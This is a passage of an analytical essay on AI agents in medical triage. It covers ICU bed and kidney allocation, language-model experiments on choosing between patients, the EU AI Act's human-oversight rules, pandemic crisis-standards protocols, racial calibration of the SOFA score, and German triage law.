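An agent that had to choose immediately and aimed only to save as many lives as possible should still choose B. But B's range is wide because too little is known about B, so ranking the same estimates differently can't make the choice safer. A blood test or an examination might narrow the range. Even with exact figures, there would still be a value conflict if the staff disagreed about whether benefit should decide who gets the bed.

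### What happens to the bed in the meantime

Keeping the bed empty until a doctor has examined both patients can change which of them would benefit more from it. Suppose the wait is two hours, and that spending it on the ward lowers A's chance of survival by 2 points and B's by 10, even if they get the bed afterwards. A's average gain from the bed then falls from 20 points to 18, and B's from 25 to 15. A doctor who chose A at that point would be right, but only because B had spent two hours without treatment that might have helped her.

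The agent could instead ask for one patient to be admitted provisionally. If the doctor later prefers the other, that patient will have lost 2 points by waiting if B was admitted first, and 10 if A was. When the agent can't tell who should have the bed, it should therefore propose the patient who would lose more by waiting.

The next table compares the options against a baseline of leaving both patients on the ward. It assumes that the examination reveals exactly how much each patient would gain and that the doctor then chooses the one who would gain more. It also assumes that a patient who has to leave the unit after two hours gets no lasting benefit from that time.

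| First two hours | Then | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bed empty | Doctor chooses | 20.5 points |
| A in the bed | Doctor chooses | 21.8 points |
| B in the bed | No review | 25.0 points |
| B in the bed | Doctor chooses | 26.2 points |

If the bed stays empty during the review, the two patients do worse than if B had been admitted at once without a review, even though the doctor learns everything. The review is still worth having, but it adds only about one point.

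The provisional choice is often hard to undo, which these figures don't reflect. After two hours B may be on a ventilator, her family will have seen her settled, and most doctors would find it much harder to move her out than to refuse her at the start. If the staff would never move her, the provisional choice is final and the agent should not make it. The agent could ask the doctor on call to decide within minutes who goes in now and, after the examination, whether that patient should stay.

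A better reason to keep a bed empty is that a sicker patient may soon need it. If that patient would gain 50 points from the bed and B would gain 25, refusing B is worthwhile only if the sicker patient is more than 50% likely to need it.

### Finding a second bed

Moving a patient already in the unit to a ward may free a second bed. Patient C, who is recovering from surgery, has a 97% chance of surviving if he stays another night and 94% if he goes to a ward now. Finding him a ward bed and handing him over takes two hours. If B takes the free bed at once and A takes C's bed two hours later, B's chance of survival rises by 25 percentage points, A's rises by 18 and C's falls by 3. The net gain is 40 points, far more than choosing between A and B could achieve.

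Hummel and colleagues ask how certain a prediction, such as one of length of stay, must be before it can support a decision to move a patient, and note that the AI Act sets no threshold. The example suggests that the certainty required depends on the decision. Moving C saves lives on balance as long as he loses less than 18 points, so a rough prediction is enough. To choose between A and B, the agent would need estimates accurate to within a few points. The tool's makers may therefore have picked the easier of the two problems. But C did not agree to give up three points for a stranger, and some people would say that a patient already in a bed has a stronger claim to it. A clinician should decide whether to move C and explain the decision to him.

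The agent can itself start the search for intensive-care patients who could move to a ward. It can list those with the lowest predicted risk, ask whether the wards have beds and nurses for them, and send the list to the coordinator, who then looks at each patient. KC and Terwiesch's findings suggest starting with the least severely ill.

Closer monitoring on the ward can begin even sooner. If an intensive-care nurse checks B every fifteen minutes and starts what treatment she can, B might lose 5 points in two hours instead of 10. B would then still gain 20 points from the bed after the wait, so the delay would no longer put A ahead. The agent can ask for more frequent observations without waiting for a doctor, since anyone can cancel the request. However, in a full unit, the nurse would probably have to leave another patient to do this.

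Another hospital may have a bed. A might be the better patient to send, even though B needs care more urgently, because A is more stable and better able to tolerate the journey. If the journey and the delay reduce A's gain by 4 points, A still gains 16. The agent can find out which hospitals have room and how long an ambulance would take, but a clinician has to judge whether the patient is fit to travel.

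A time-limited trial of intensive care is useful when nobody can tell whether the treatment will work. The clinicians and the patient or family agree in advance how long the trial will last, perhaps 48 hours, and what would count as improvement. If the patient does not improve, they change the aim of care to comfort. A trial suits B, whose range is wide, because her response to treatment would narrow it. It might also suit the widow, if she or whoever decides for her accepts the terms.

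The trial takes up a bed now and only limits how long the patient is likely to need it. The agent can track the agreed signs and remind the team when the review is due. It should not bring the review forward when another patient needs the bed, because the family agreed to judge the treatment by the patient's response.

### Sending the cases to one clinician

Suppose the agent defers A's case to a ward doctor and B's to an emergency department doctor, and asks each doctor whether their patient would benefit from intensive care. Both correctly answer yes, and the bed goes to the patient whose doctor answers first. If the two doctors are equally likely to answer first, about 107.5 patients will survive per 100 such pairs, compared with 110 if B always gets the bed. More accurate answers would not help, because neither doctor compared the two patients.

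Sending both cases to the same doctor an hour apart is little better, since she may assign the bed before she knows about the second patient. The agent should send one message to someone who controls the bed, such as the unit's coordinator. The message should cover A, B and any patient who might be fit to leave the unit. It should state how many beds are free, what each patient loses by waiting, and what the agent has already started. A doctor who is treating only one of the patients can add information, but may find it hard to argue against her own patient.

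New patients keep arriving, so the agent also needs a rule for when to stop adding them to the message, or it might never send it. The agent could include everyone who is likely to need the bed before another bed becomes free, and send the message as soon as waiting for the rest would harm any of them. If the coordinator does not answer, the agent should pass all the cases together to the next person on call.

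This arrangement gives one person a lot of power, and a tired or prejudiced coordinator will affect every patient in the message. Recording each choice and the reason for it would at least let others check for a pattern later.

### Whether the agent should rank the patients

Staff already have to rank patients, often at night and in a hurry, and an agent could do it more consistently. In *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical tool that ranks every patient in the unit by the risk of getting worse in the next six hours, which staff would use to decide whom to visit first. Freyer and colleagues think such a tool fits existing medical device rules well because it has one narrow purpose and recommends no treatment.

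Leaving patients unranked may also achieve less than it seems to, because a coordinator who sees each patient's predicted stay, risk of death and risk of return can sort the list by any of the three in a few seconds. The coordinator is then using a ranking that the bed tool's makers have not chosen or tested. If the makers published a ranking by benefit, others could examine the criterion and check whether it treated some groups of patients worse.

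But a ranking makes a disputed choice of criterion look like a finding. Whoever programs the agent to sort by chance of survival has decided in favour of A, and a busy doctor may not realise that anyone made that decision. Freyer and colleagues warn that systems that influence priorities across several patients can build in bias or make contentious decisions about who gets care first. Ordering visits is also much less serious than allocating a bed, because a nurse who sees the wrong patient first can see the other one ten minutes later.

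Past decisions can distort the estimates too. If a hospital's doctors used to refuse intensive care to patients with dementia unless the patients were otherwise strong, its records would contain few frail patients with dementia who received it. The agent's estimate of how much such a patient would benefit would be little more than a guess, but the agent would still rank her among the others.

The agent has good reason to rank patients when one clearly gains more and the hospital has openly adopted benefit as its criterion. The case for ranking A and B is weak, so the agent should show both gains with their ranges, point out that A has the higher chance of survival but B is expected to benefit more, and not rank them. The coordinator will still see that 25 is more than 20, so little useful information is lost. Some regions have triage scores or laws for a declared crisis, but when the unit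 is full on an ordinary night, the hospital has to choose the criterion itself.

### How few tools are ready

All of this assumes that the agent's estimates are good enough to use, and the evidence for most intensive-care AI is thin. In *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues (2025) rated 34 systematic reviews by how close the AI in them had come to routine use. They found evidence of only offline prototypes in 29 reviews, of software connected to a clinical system in two, and of supervised use in three. No review had evidence of routine, regulated use. These counts do not show what share of tools is ready, because they count reviews, many of which cover the same studies.

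The reviews mostly reported how well the software separated high-risk patients from low-risk ones. They rarely reported calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates. An agent needs all four survival probabilities in the example to be nearly right to tell a gain of 20 points from a gain of 25. Żerdziński and colleagues conclude that the evidence justifies closely governed pilots, but not routine use of software that determines triage or treatment.

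Freyer and colleagues list 26 AI products approved for use in intensive care, but found no studies of AI agents there. Most of the products help with diagnosis, for instance by reading chest x-rays or heart tracings. Approval shows that a product met the rules for its stated purpose, which is usually much narrower than choosing who gets a bed.

### Article 14 and its start date

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*, requires developers to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, intervene and halt it.

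Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine what it means for the Act to name this bias explicitly. Awareness may not be enough on a night shift, because a doctor who knows about automation bias can still lack the time to examine both patients.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

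Hummel and colleagues place their bed tool in Annex III, among the systems that evaluate people's eligibility for healthcare services, so the earlier date would apply. The developer would certify the tool without an outside body. The hospital would have to assess the tool's effect on patients' fundamental rights before using it, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to act.

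Hummel and colleagues are not sure whether the tool is also a medical device. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical device counts as high-risk under the Act if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Hummel and colleagues think their tool would not need outside assessment. But Freyer and colleagues' list of approved products includes Pacmed Critical, which does something close to what the bed tool does. It predicts death or return to intensive care within seven days. If regulators treated the bed tool as a device that needs outside assessment, the later date could apply.

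Under either classification, Article 14 concerns whether people can oversee the system, and a hospital could comply with it for each patient separately. Two well-trained doctors, each free to override the agent, could still approve the same bed for A and for B. The hospital would need its own rule that competing cases go to the same person.

For medical devices, the duty may also change. The amended Act allows limits on several of its requirements, including Article 14, where product law protects people equally well, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A separate reform of device law, proposed by the Commission in December 2025, would go further and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

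The European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicated requirements on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote in mid-December and would then have to negotiate the final text with the Council, which represents the member states.

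## Two patients and one kidney: whether a model notices that a choice is open

In the intensive-care example, the choice between two patients depended on whether the hospital ranked them by survival or by benefit. An agent should hand a disputed choice like this to a person, but it can do so only if it recognises the dispute. Two experiments have tested language models on such choices, using pairs of patients who need the same kidney. The models nearly always picked a patient in one experiment, while most of those in the other asked for a random draw.

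### Nine models choose between patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models pairs of fictional patients and asked who should get the only available kidney. They told the models that the transplant almost always succeeds and that a patient who doesn't receive it will probably die within a year. Real allocation also depends on medical compatibility and transport, so the experiment tests value judgments rather than the ability to run a transplant list.

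The main set of 14 pairs came from a study of human choices that McElfresh and colleagues published in 2021. The patients differed in age (18 to 90), drinks per day before diagnosis (none to two) and number of dependent children (none to two). Nine pairs varied a single attribute, and the other five varied several. For example, one pair compared a 55-year-old who had two drinks a day and two children with an 18-year-old who did not drink and had no children. Each model answered the whole set 60 times.

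People chose against the majority in 17.31% of their responses. The published figures for the models range from 0.24% to 6.19%, but judging by the detailed results, they count how often a model departed from its own usual answer, not from the human majority. They therefore measure each model's consistency, and a model that contradicted most people on every pair could still score 0%.

One objection is that a person asked 60 times would probably repeat herself, just as the model does. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would install one model and consult it repeatedly. That model might turn down the same kind of patient every time, whereas ten doctors with different views would not all do so.

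The models mostly agreed with the majority in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They differed more over the number of children, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually preferred the patient with fewer. Describing the second patient first changed Claude's preferred patient in 36% of the pairs, and reordering the questions changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's in up to 43%. Nearly all of these changes occurred in pairs where the patients had different numbers of children. A hospital that got the same answer 60 times might assume the judgment is firm, so it should also swap the two descriptions and ask again.

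In another test, 289 people and the models compared patients who were 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People generally put age first but made exceptions, for instance when the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models almost always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or cancer history. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 almost always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of age or cancer history.

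### Adding a coin flip

Dickerson and colleagues then gave people and models the option to flip a coin. People used it across most of the pairs, but the models hardly did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still far less than people did. Rewording the option made little difference, even when it read "I need more information", which would have been a reasonable answer because the models knew only three facts about each patient.

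The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people, then tested how well the models predicted 1,320 more choices by the same people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% correct when it had to pick a patient, and from 45% to 66% when a coin flip was also possible. A decision tree, a much simpler program, did about as well (78% and 64%).

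All four models began flipping coins only after this training. But more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they did not flip a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned when indecision is appropriate.

This conclusion may be too harsh. People's coin flips were spread fairly evenly across the 14 pairs, so a flip may depend more on the person than on the pair, and the models did not know whose choice they were predicting. Suppose a fifth of people would flip a coin on any given pair. A model that flipped a coin a fifth of the time would match the human rate exactly, yet 80% of its flips would fall where the person had chosen a patient, and it would miss 80% of the human flips.

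All nine models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and their developers have since replaced most of them. Somewhat newer models are just as consistent. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.2, 50 clinical dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each. Asked ten times, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the dilemmas. A panel of 25 physicians was much more divided, and in 24 dilemmas no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The models' answers varied no more on the dilemmas that split the physicians than on the rest. But the models had no option to defer, so the test did not measure whether they would have deferred.

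### Models that preferred a random draw

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, three of the four researchers who ran the kidney experiment, later got nearly the opposite result. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The two patients were alike except that one had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs, which can contribute to kidney failure. That patient had stopped after the diagnosis, and the doctor expected both to do equally well after a transplant. The models could choose either patient or "decide randomly".

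Among people who had answered the same question in an earlier study, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, while the models chose the random draw in 82.6% of trials. In a related test, the models held a patient with such a habit about as responsible for it as people did (4.43 out of 5, compared with 4.42). But the models were more inclined to call it unfair to decide based on the habit (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9).

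The wording of the option explains little of the difference between the two experiments. Hosseini and colleagues retested five of the models with different wordings. The option received 79.3% of answers as "decide randomly", 73.5% as "flip a coin" and 59.1% as "decline to choose".

The surrounding questions had a larger effect. The models had answered many scenarios in one conversation, along with questions about blame and fairness. When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%.

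The difference in patients probably matters most. Hosseini and colleagues point out that the earlier pairs differed in attributes such as age, which many people consider a legitimate reason to prefer one patient, while their own pairs differed only in blame. This can't be the whole explanation, because three of the 14 earlier pairs differed only in drinking, and the models usually chose the lighter drinker. But the earlier prompt left open the possibility that the heavier drinker would do worse after the transplant, and the later one ruled it out. If this is the reason, the models were mostly responding to expected outcomes in both experiments.

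Llama 3.3 was the only model used in both experiments, and the researchers did not test the newer models on the earlier pairs, so nobody can yet separate the effect of the model from the effect of the scenario.

Choosing a random draw does not show that a model noticed an open question. Hosseini and colleagues examined the reasoning in 279 trials where a model rated the patient highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97% of them, the model acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside as an unfair basis for the decision. This figure is rough because it comes from a keyword search. If blame should not count, the two patients have equal claims and a draw is a sensible way to choose between them. Although the draw appears neutral, an agent that recommends it for this reason has taken a side on whether blame should count. That question is disputed, and most people in the comparison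 group thought blame should count.

### Telling an open choice from a tie

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) offers a way to tell equal claims from an open choice. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Philosophers check for this with the small-improvement test, in which they make one option slightly better and see whether that decides the choice.

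Suppose the 84-year-old widow with pneumonia and cancer has thought carefully and has no preference between intensive care and comfort care. If the two were exactly equal for her, one extra day of life in intensive care would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after hearing about the extra day, the two were not equal. More facts might not help, because she could know exactly how each option would go and still be torn between more time and an easier death. A minority of philosophers think instead that one option is always better, or the two are equal, even if nobody can tell.

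The same test would work on the models that chose at random. If the models picked the patient without the habit once that patient had a slightly better outlook, that would show they had been treating the two as equal. Neither experiment included this test.

An agent that uses a single weighted score can never find two options incommensurable. It scores each option on each aim, multiplies the scores by fixed weights, and adds them up. One total is higher or the two are equal, so the agent always has an answer, and a slight improvement to either option breaks a tie. Whoever chose the weights has already settled the conflict between the aims. Wang's example is a simulation of American liver allocation by Bertsimas and colleagues (2020). One rule they tested ranked patients by urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. Once the penalty is fixed, the rule ranks every patient,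 but the simulation can't determine how large the penalty should be.

Another common method discards any option that some other option matches or beats on every aim, and lists the rest. This is useful for removing bad options, but it doesn't identify which choices are hard. A bitter medicine that saves a patient's life and a sweet one that does nothing would both stay on the list because the second tastes better, even though the choice between them is easy.

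Language models do not calculate a score in this way, so Wang's argument does not apply to them directly. They can also write that a choice is hard. Wang doubts that training on human choices would make such statements reliable, because a record of what someone chose seldom shows whether they preferred that option or just picked one.

A model's probabilities don't reliably show whether it treats a choice as open. It may give each patient a probability of about 50% because it lacks the information to identify the better match for the kidney, or because the two patients are alike in every respect that matters. Probabilities near 100% are no more informative, since the models tested by Dickerson and by Chandak gave steady answers to questions that divide people. A rule that defers when repeated answers disagree, as MIRA-v2's does, would not refer those questions to a clinician.

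### Defer, draw lots or let the agent decide

Wang sees three ways for an agent to handle a choice it has identified as open: defer to a human, pick at random, or resolve the choice itself.

Wang uses "resolving a choice" to mean reconsidering what one cares about and coming to prefer one option, as a person who is torn can do, rather than just producing an answer. Wang knows of no technology that lets an agent revise its aims the way people do. If one existed, the agent might revise them in ways its users would not want, and its decisions would be harder to explain. Wang leaves open whether anyone should build it. A simpler objection in the kidney case is that neither patient has agreed to let the agent decide whose claim matters more.

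Wang warns that deferring to a person defeats the purpose of an agent when choices are fast and frequent, as they are for a self-driving car, and thinks the same is probably true in healthcare. This seems right for some clinical tasks. If an agent reorders a nurse's visits every few minutes, weighing one patient's urgency against another's wait, nobody could review each change. Donor kidneys arrive much less often, so a person can usually decide, but must do so quickly because a kidney deteriorates outside the body.

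Random choice takes little time or effort and may be fairer than the alternatives. It seems fine for choosing between two holiday destinations, but Wang thinks it is often inappropriate when much is at stake. It also weakens accountability, because the outcome no longer depends on anyone's reasons.

### The unanimity test

Wang suggests a way for an agent to detect open choices. The method builds on work by Hájek and Rabinowicz (2022), who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is reasonable to prefer either one. The agent would hold several sets of weights, each a reasonable way to balance the aims. If the same option ranks first under every set, the agent chooses it. If different options rank first under different sets, the choice is open.

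Suppose a hospital scores kidney patients from 0 to 1 on how much they would benefit from a transplant and on how long they have waited. Patient A scores 1.0 on benefit and 0.4 on waiting time, B scores 0.8 and 0.7, and C scores 0.6 on both. The hospital allows any weight from 0.5 to 0.7 on benefit, with the rest on waiting time.

| Weight on benefit | A | B | C | A with a slightly longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
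| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

B ranks ahead of A when the weight is below 0.6, and A ranks ahead when it is above 0.6. The hospital allows weights on both sides of 0.6, so the agent defers to the clinician. It can still rule out C, who ranks below both A and B at every permitted weight, so the clinician has only two patients to compare.

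In the last column, A's waiting score rises from 0.4 to 0.42. An agent with a single weight of 0.6 would have found A and B tied before this tiny change and would now give A the kidney. The order now flips at a weight of about 0.58, which is still inside the permitted range, so the choice stays open under the unanimity test. A would win at every permitted weight only if the waiting score rose above 0.5.

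Wang has not built such an agent and expects it to be slower and more expensive than an ordinary one. A simple score like this needs little extra computation, because the gap between two patients' scores changes in a straight line as the weight changes. A patient who is ahead at 0.5 and at 0.7 is therefore ahead everywhere in between, so the agent needs to check only those two weights.

The test assumes that the scores are right. If A's benefit were 0.9 instead of 1.0, B would rank higher at every permitted weight and there would be nothing to defer. So the agent should vary the scores within their margins of error and see whether the answer changes before it sends the case on as a value conflict. If the answer does change, a blood test may resolve the case without a value judgment.

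Agreement between the sets of weights can also be misleading. They all cover the same aims, so they may agree only because the hospital left an aim out. Many people in the kidney experiment, for example, thought dependent children should count, but neither score here includes them.

### Who sets the permitted range

Whoever sets the range has a lot of control over the result. The agent would give the kidney to A if the range were 0.62 to 0.70 and to B if it were 0.50 to 0.58, in both cases without asking a clinician. A wide range sends more cases to clinicians, so a hospital with a backlog will be tempted to narrow it, just as it might lower a confidence threshold to save time. Narrowing the range is harder to defend, because the hospital would be excluding some reasonable views.

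The software's developer is badly placed to choose the range because it has no authority to decide how much a year of waiting is worth. Ethicists could explain the arguments, but Wang notes that a small group of experts would not represent the public. Surveys would represent the public at least roughly, but people may want to count things that a hospital has good reason to exclude. Some participants in the research that Dickerson and colleagues drew on were willing to weigh a patient's criminal record against the number of children. Someone therefore has to decide which aims are allowed before a survey measures how much weight people give them. The best candidate is a body that answers to the public and publishes the range with its other allocation rules.

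Even then, the ends of the range will be somewhat arbitrary. Few people could explain why a weight of 0.50 is reasonable and 0.49 is not. The hospital can limit the harm by checking how many cases would switch between the model and a person if each end moved a little, and by sending those cases to a person as well.

### A clinician or a lottery

When the test leaves A and B unresolved, the hospital can ask a clinician or draw lots. The strongest reason to ask a clinician first is that she may discover the choice is not open. She might learn that A has an infection and can't have surgery this week, or that B's recorded waiting time omits two years at another hospital. She can also give reasons for her choice, which the patient who loses can challenge.

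Suppose she finds nothing new. She is trained to judge how much each patient would benefit, but she has no more expertise than anyone else in deciding how much benefit should count against a long wait, and a colleague may answer differently. In nearly half of the dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues used, the physicians split 70–30 or more evenly, so two of them chosen at random would disagree at least 42% of the time on such a case.

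If 60% of physicians would give the kidney to patient A and 40% to patient B, and whoever is on call decides, the patients are already in a lottery they don't know about. B has a 40% chance, which depends on the rota. The doctor on call may also unknowingly favour the patient who reminds her of her father. An open draw would give each patient a known chance and remove that kind of favouritism.

The hospital could also make the odds unequal, though even odds are easier to explain. After the small change to A's waiting score, A wins across about 58% of the permitted range of weights, so A could get a 58% chance. That figure is less precise than it looks, because it treats every weight in the range as equally plausible, and the range exists only because nobody could justify exact weights.

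A draw would be wrong for the widow's choice between intensive care and comfort care, because that choice is hers. A and B are different people with competing claims, and neither has the right to decide for the other.

Many people would also object to drawing lots between patients they do not consider equal. The two-thirds who gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit would probably think a draw ignored something important. The hospital can answer this objection only by deciding in advance whether such habits count, and by drawing lots only between patients who rank equally under its published weights.

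The language model should not make the draw itself. Dickerson and colleagues cite several studies in which models failed to choose randomly when asked to, even in games of rock-paper-scissors. An ordinary random-number program can make the draw, and the hospital should record the result so that nobody can repeat the draw until a favoured patient wins.

A lottery could also serve as the default when no clinician answers in time. The agent would send A's and B's cases to a clinician and set a deadline that leaves enough time to transplant the kidney. If she finds a reason to prefer one of them under the published rule, that patient gets the kidney. If she finds none, or never opens the message, the lottery decides, and the agent's preference has no effect on who is chosen.

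## Allocation rules written in advance: pandemic protocols and German triage law

A doctor with one bed and two patients has to choose a criterion as well as a patient if no one has set one beforehand. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American states and hospitals wrote crisis standards of care, which are rules for deciding who gets treatment once they could no longer treat everyone in the usual way. Germany's parliament set its rule by statute, which the country's highest court later struck down.

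A rule written in advance saves time, gives similar patients the same answer whoever is on shift, and spares the doctor at the bedside from deciding alone. DIVI, the German association for intensive care and emergency medicine, warned that hospitals without a rule would often decide case by case with no clear criteria. It called the legal uncertainty an "unbearable" burden on doctors, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021).

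### A protocol from Pittsburgh

Many American hospitals adapted a model policy that the University of Pittsburgh published in 2020 and Douglas White and Bernard Lo described in *JAMA*. It starts from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points each for the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys, with higher totals for sicker patients. The policy converts the total into priority points and adds more for a short life expectancy.

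| Finding | Priority points |
|---|---|
| SOFA below 6 | 1 |
| SOFA 6–8 | 2 |
| SOFA 9–11 | 3 |
| SOFA 12 or more | 4 |
| Death expected within five years even if treatment succeeds | 2 more |
| Death expected within one year even if treatment succeeds | 4 more |

Patients with fewer points come first. Suppose the widow with pneumonia and advanced cancer wants intensive care and has a SOFA score of 5, while the student with falling blood pressure has a score of 8. The widow gets 1 point for her SOFA score and 4 for her cancer, a total of 5. The student has only 2 points, so she gets the bed, although her organs are in a worse state than the widow's.

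A hospital can also sort patients into three groups, with 1–3, 4–5 and 6–8 points. These groups are so broad that there will be many ties. For example, patients with SOFA scores of 3 and 11 both fall into the first group if neither has a life-limiting illness. The tie-breakers favour younger patients, grouped in wide age bands, and people whose work is vital to the emergency response. If patients are still tied, the hospital draws lots.

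A triage officer, usually an experienced intensive-care doctor, applies the rule with a small team. The officer treats none of the patients, so the treating doctor can argue for her own patient without having to refuse someone else's. Patients get a bed for a trial period. The team then reassesses them, and a patient who is getting much worse can lose the bed to someone who is waiting. A family can appeal against a refusal only on the ground that the team misapplied the rule, and the team rechecks its calculation immediately. Families can appeal against the withdrawal of a bed on wider grounds, and a separate committee hears those appeals.

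The first version of the policy listed illnesses, such as moderate dementia, that counted against a patient in the scoring. A later version replaced the list with the estimates of life expectancy in the table. Disability groups complained to federal civil rights officials about Pennsylvania's own guidelines. In April 2020 the state removed the criteria that lowered priority for particular disabilities, and it required an individual assessment of each patient.

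### How well the score predicts death

SOFA is moderately good at ranking patients by risk of death. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* tested it in two large American databases. In one, a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor about 77% to 79% of the time in three ethnic groups, and considerably less often among Asian patients. In the other, the figure was 73% to 76%. The same score corresponded to notably different death rates in the two databases, so a hospital cannot convert a SOFA score into a probability of death without checking its own records.

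The SOFA score's calibration also differs by race. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 95,549 intensive-care patients and found that Black patients died less often than White patients with the same score. One likely reason is that the score's kidney component counts long-standing kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans, as new organ failure. Crisis standards that treat equal scores as equal risks therefore give Black patients a lower priority than their chances of survival justify.

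*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* tested whether adding the patient's age would help. The researchers fitted the scores on one set of patients and checked them on another. The table gives the percentage of patients who died and the percentage each score predicted.

| Patients | Died | SOFA alone | SOFA plus age |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, first set | 25.9 | 22.9 | 24.6 |
| Black, first set | 20.5 | 23.6 | 22.7 |
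| Hispanic, first set | 20.8 | 22.3 | 19.9 |
| White, second set | 14.5 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Black, second set | 12.0 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| Hispanic, second set | 8.9 | 13.2 | 11.9 |

In the first set, SOFA alone predicted slightly more deaths among Black patients than among White patients, but far fewer Black patients died. With age added, the score correctly predicted fewer deaths among Black patients, though the predicted difference was still smaller than the actual one. For Hispanic patients in the second set, even the score with age predicted about a third more deaths than occurred. For patients whom the researchers grouped as "other" in that set, adding age made the prediction worse.

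These errors matter most near a cut-off. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* covered 2,320 patients in the Yale New Haven health system. Black patients, but not Hispanic patients, had higher odds than White patients of scoring 6 or more, the score at which the Pittsburgh policy adds a priority point.

The evidence from COVID-19 patients is less clear on whether such scores overstate the risk. In *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, Black patients' odds of dying in hospital were 27% lower than White patients'. After adjustment for SOFA, age, other illnesses, insurance and a few other factors, the odds were about the same (ratio 1.09, 95% interval 0.77 to 1.54). Differences in age may explain much of the miscalibration, but the study could have missed a sizeable difference because the interval is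 so wide.

*The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* notes that researchers have since proposed modified scores. SOFA also now has a general revision, SOFA-2. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* found similar calibration across the recorded racial groups. But 14.3% of patients had no recorded race. They died in intensive care almost twice as often as patients overall (14.1% versus 7.2%), and their odds of death were about 1.9 times what the score implied. Perhaps some were too ill to state their race on arrival. A hospital that checks its agent for bias only among patients whose race it knows would miss this group.

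### What the German court required in 2021

In Germany, the first legal challenge came from people with severe disabilities, who complained that parliament had made no rule to protect them if intensive-care beds ran out. The constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. In December 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court held that this ban obliges parliament to act when lives are at stake and people cannot protect themselves, and that parliament had failed to do so.

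The court also examined DIVI's recommendations, which many hospitals followed although they had no legal force. It accepted their main criterion, the patient's chance of surviving the acute illness with intensive care. It objected to ranking patients by long-term survival, because people whose disability shortens their lives, or who doctors assume will die early, would regularly come last. By that reasoning, the points the Pittsburgh policy adds when death is expected within five years would be hard to defend in Germany.

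Other illnesses may count only if they significantly lower the chance of surviving the current one. The court was more worried about DIVI's reference to a clinical frailty scale, because someone who needs daily help due to a disability may score as frail without being any less likely to survive pneumonia. The judges did not object to scales in general, since a scale can make decisions faster and more consistent.

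Germany's Federal Constitutional Court left the choice of remedy to parliament, which could set criteria, require several people to decide, demand written records or improve training. But parliament had to allow for quick decisions and leave the final medical assessment to the attending doctors.

### Section 5c, and how Germany lost it

Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), doctors could allocate intensive care only by the patient's current and short-term chance of survival, and not by disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. Nobody could take a bed or ventilator from a patient to give it to a newcomer. The section applied only when an infectious disease had at least partly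 caused the shortage.

The ban on reallocation was the most disputed part. Verfassungsblog's *Für eine Neuregelung der pandemiebedingten Triage* (2024) argues that the ban makes all the other triage rules practically irrelevant. In a full unit, doctors may not compare the patients already in beds with a newcomer, so order of arrival decides most cases. This argument overstates the ban's effect a little. If a unit has 20 beds and patients stay for ten days on average, two beds come free each day, and if five people are waiting, the doctors still need a rule for choosing among them.

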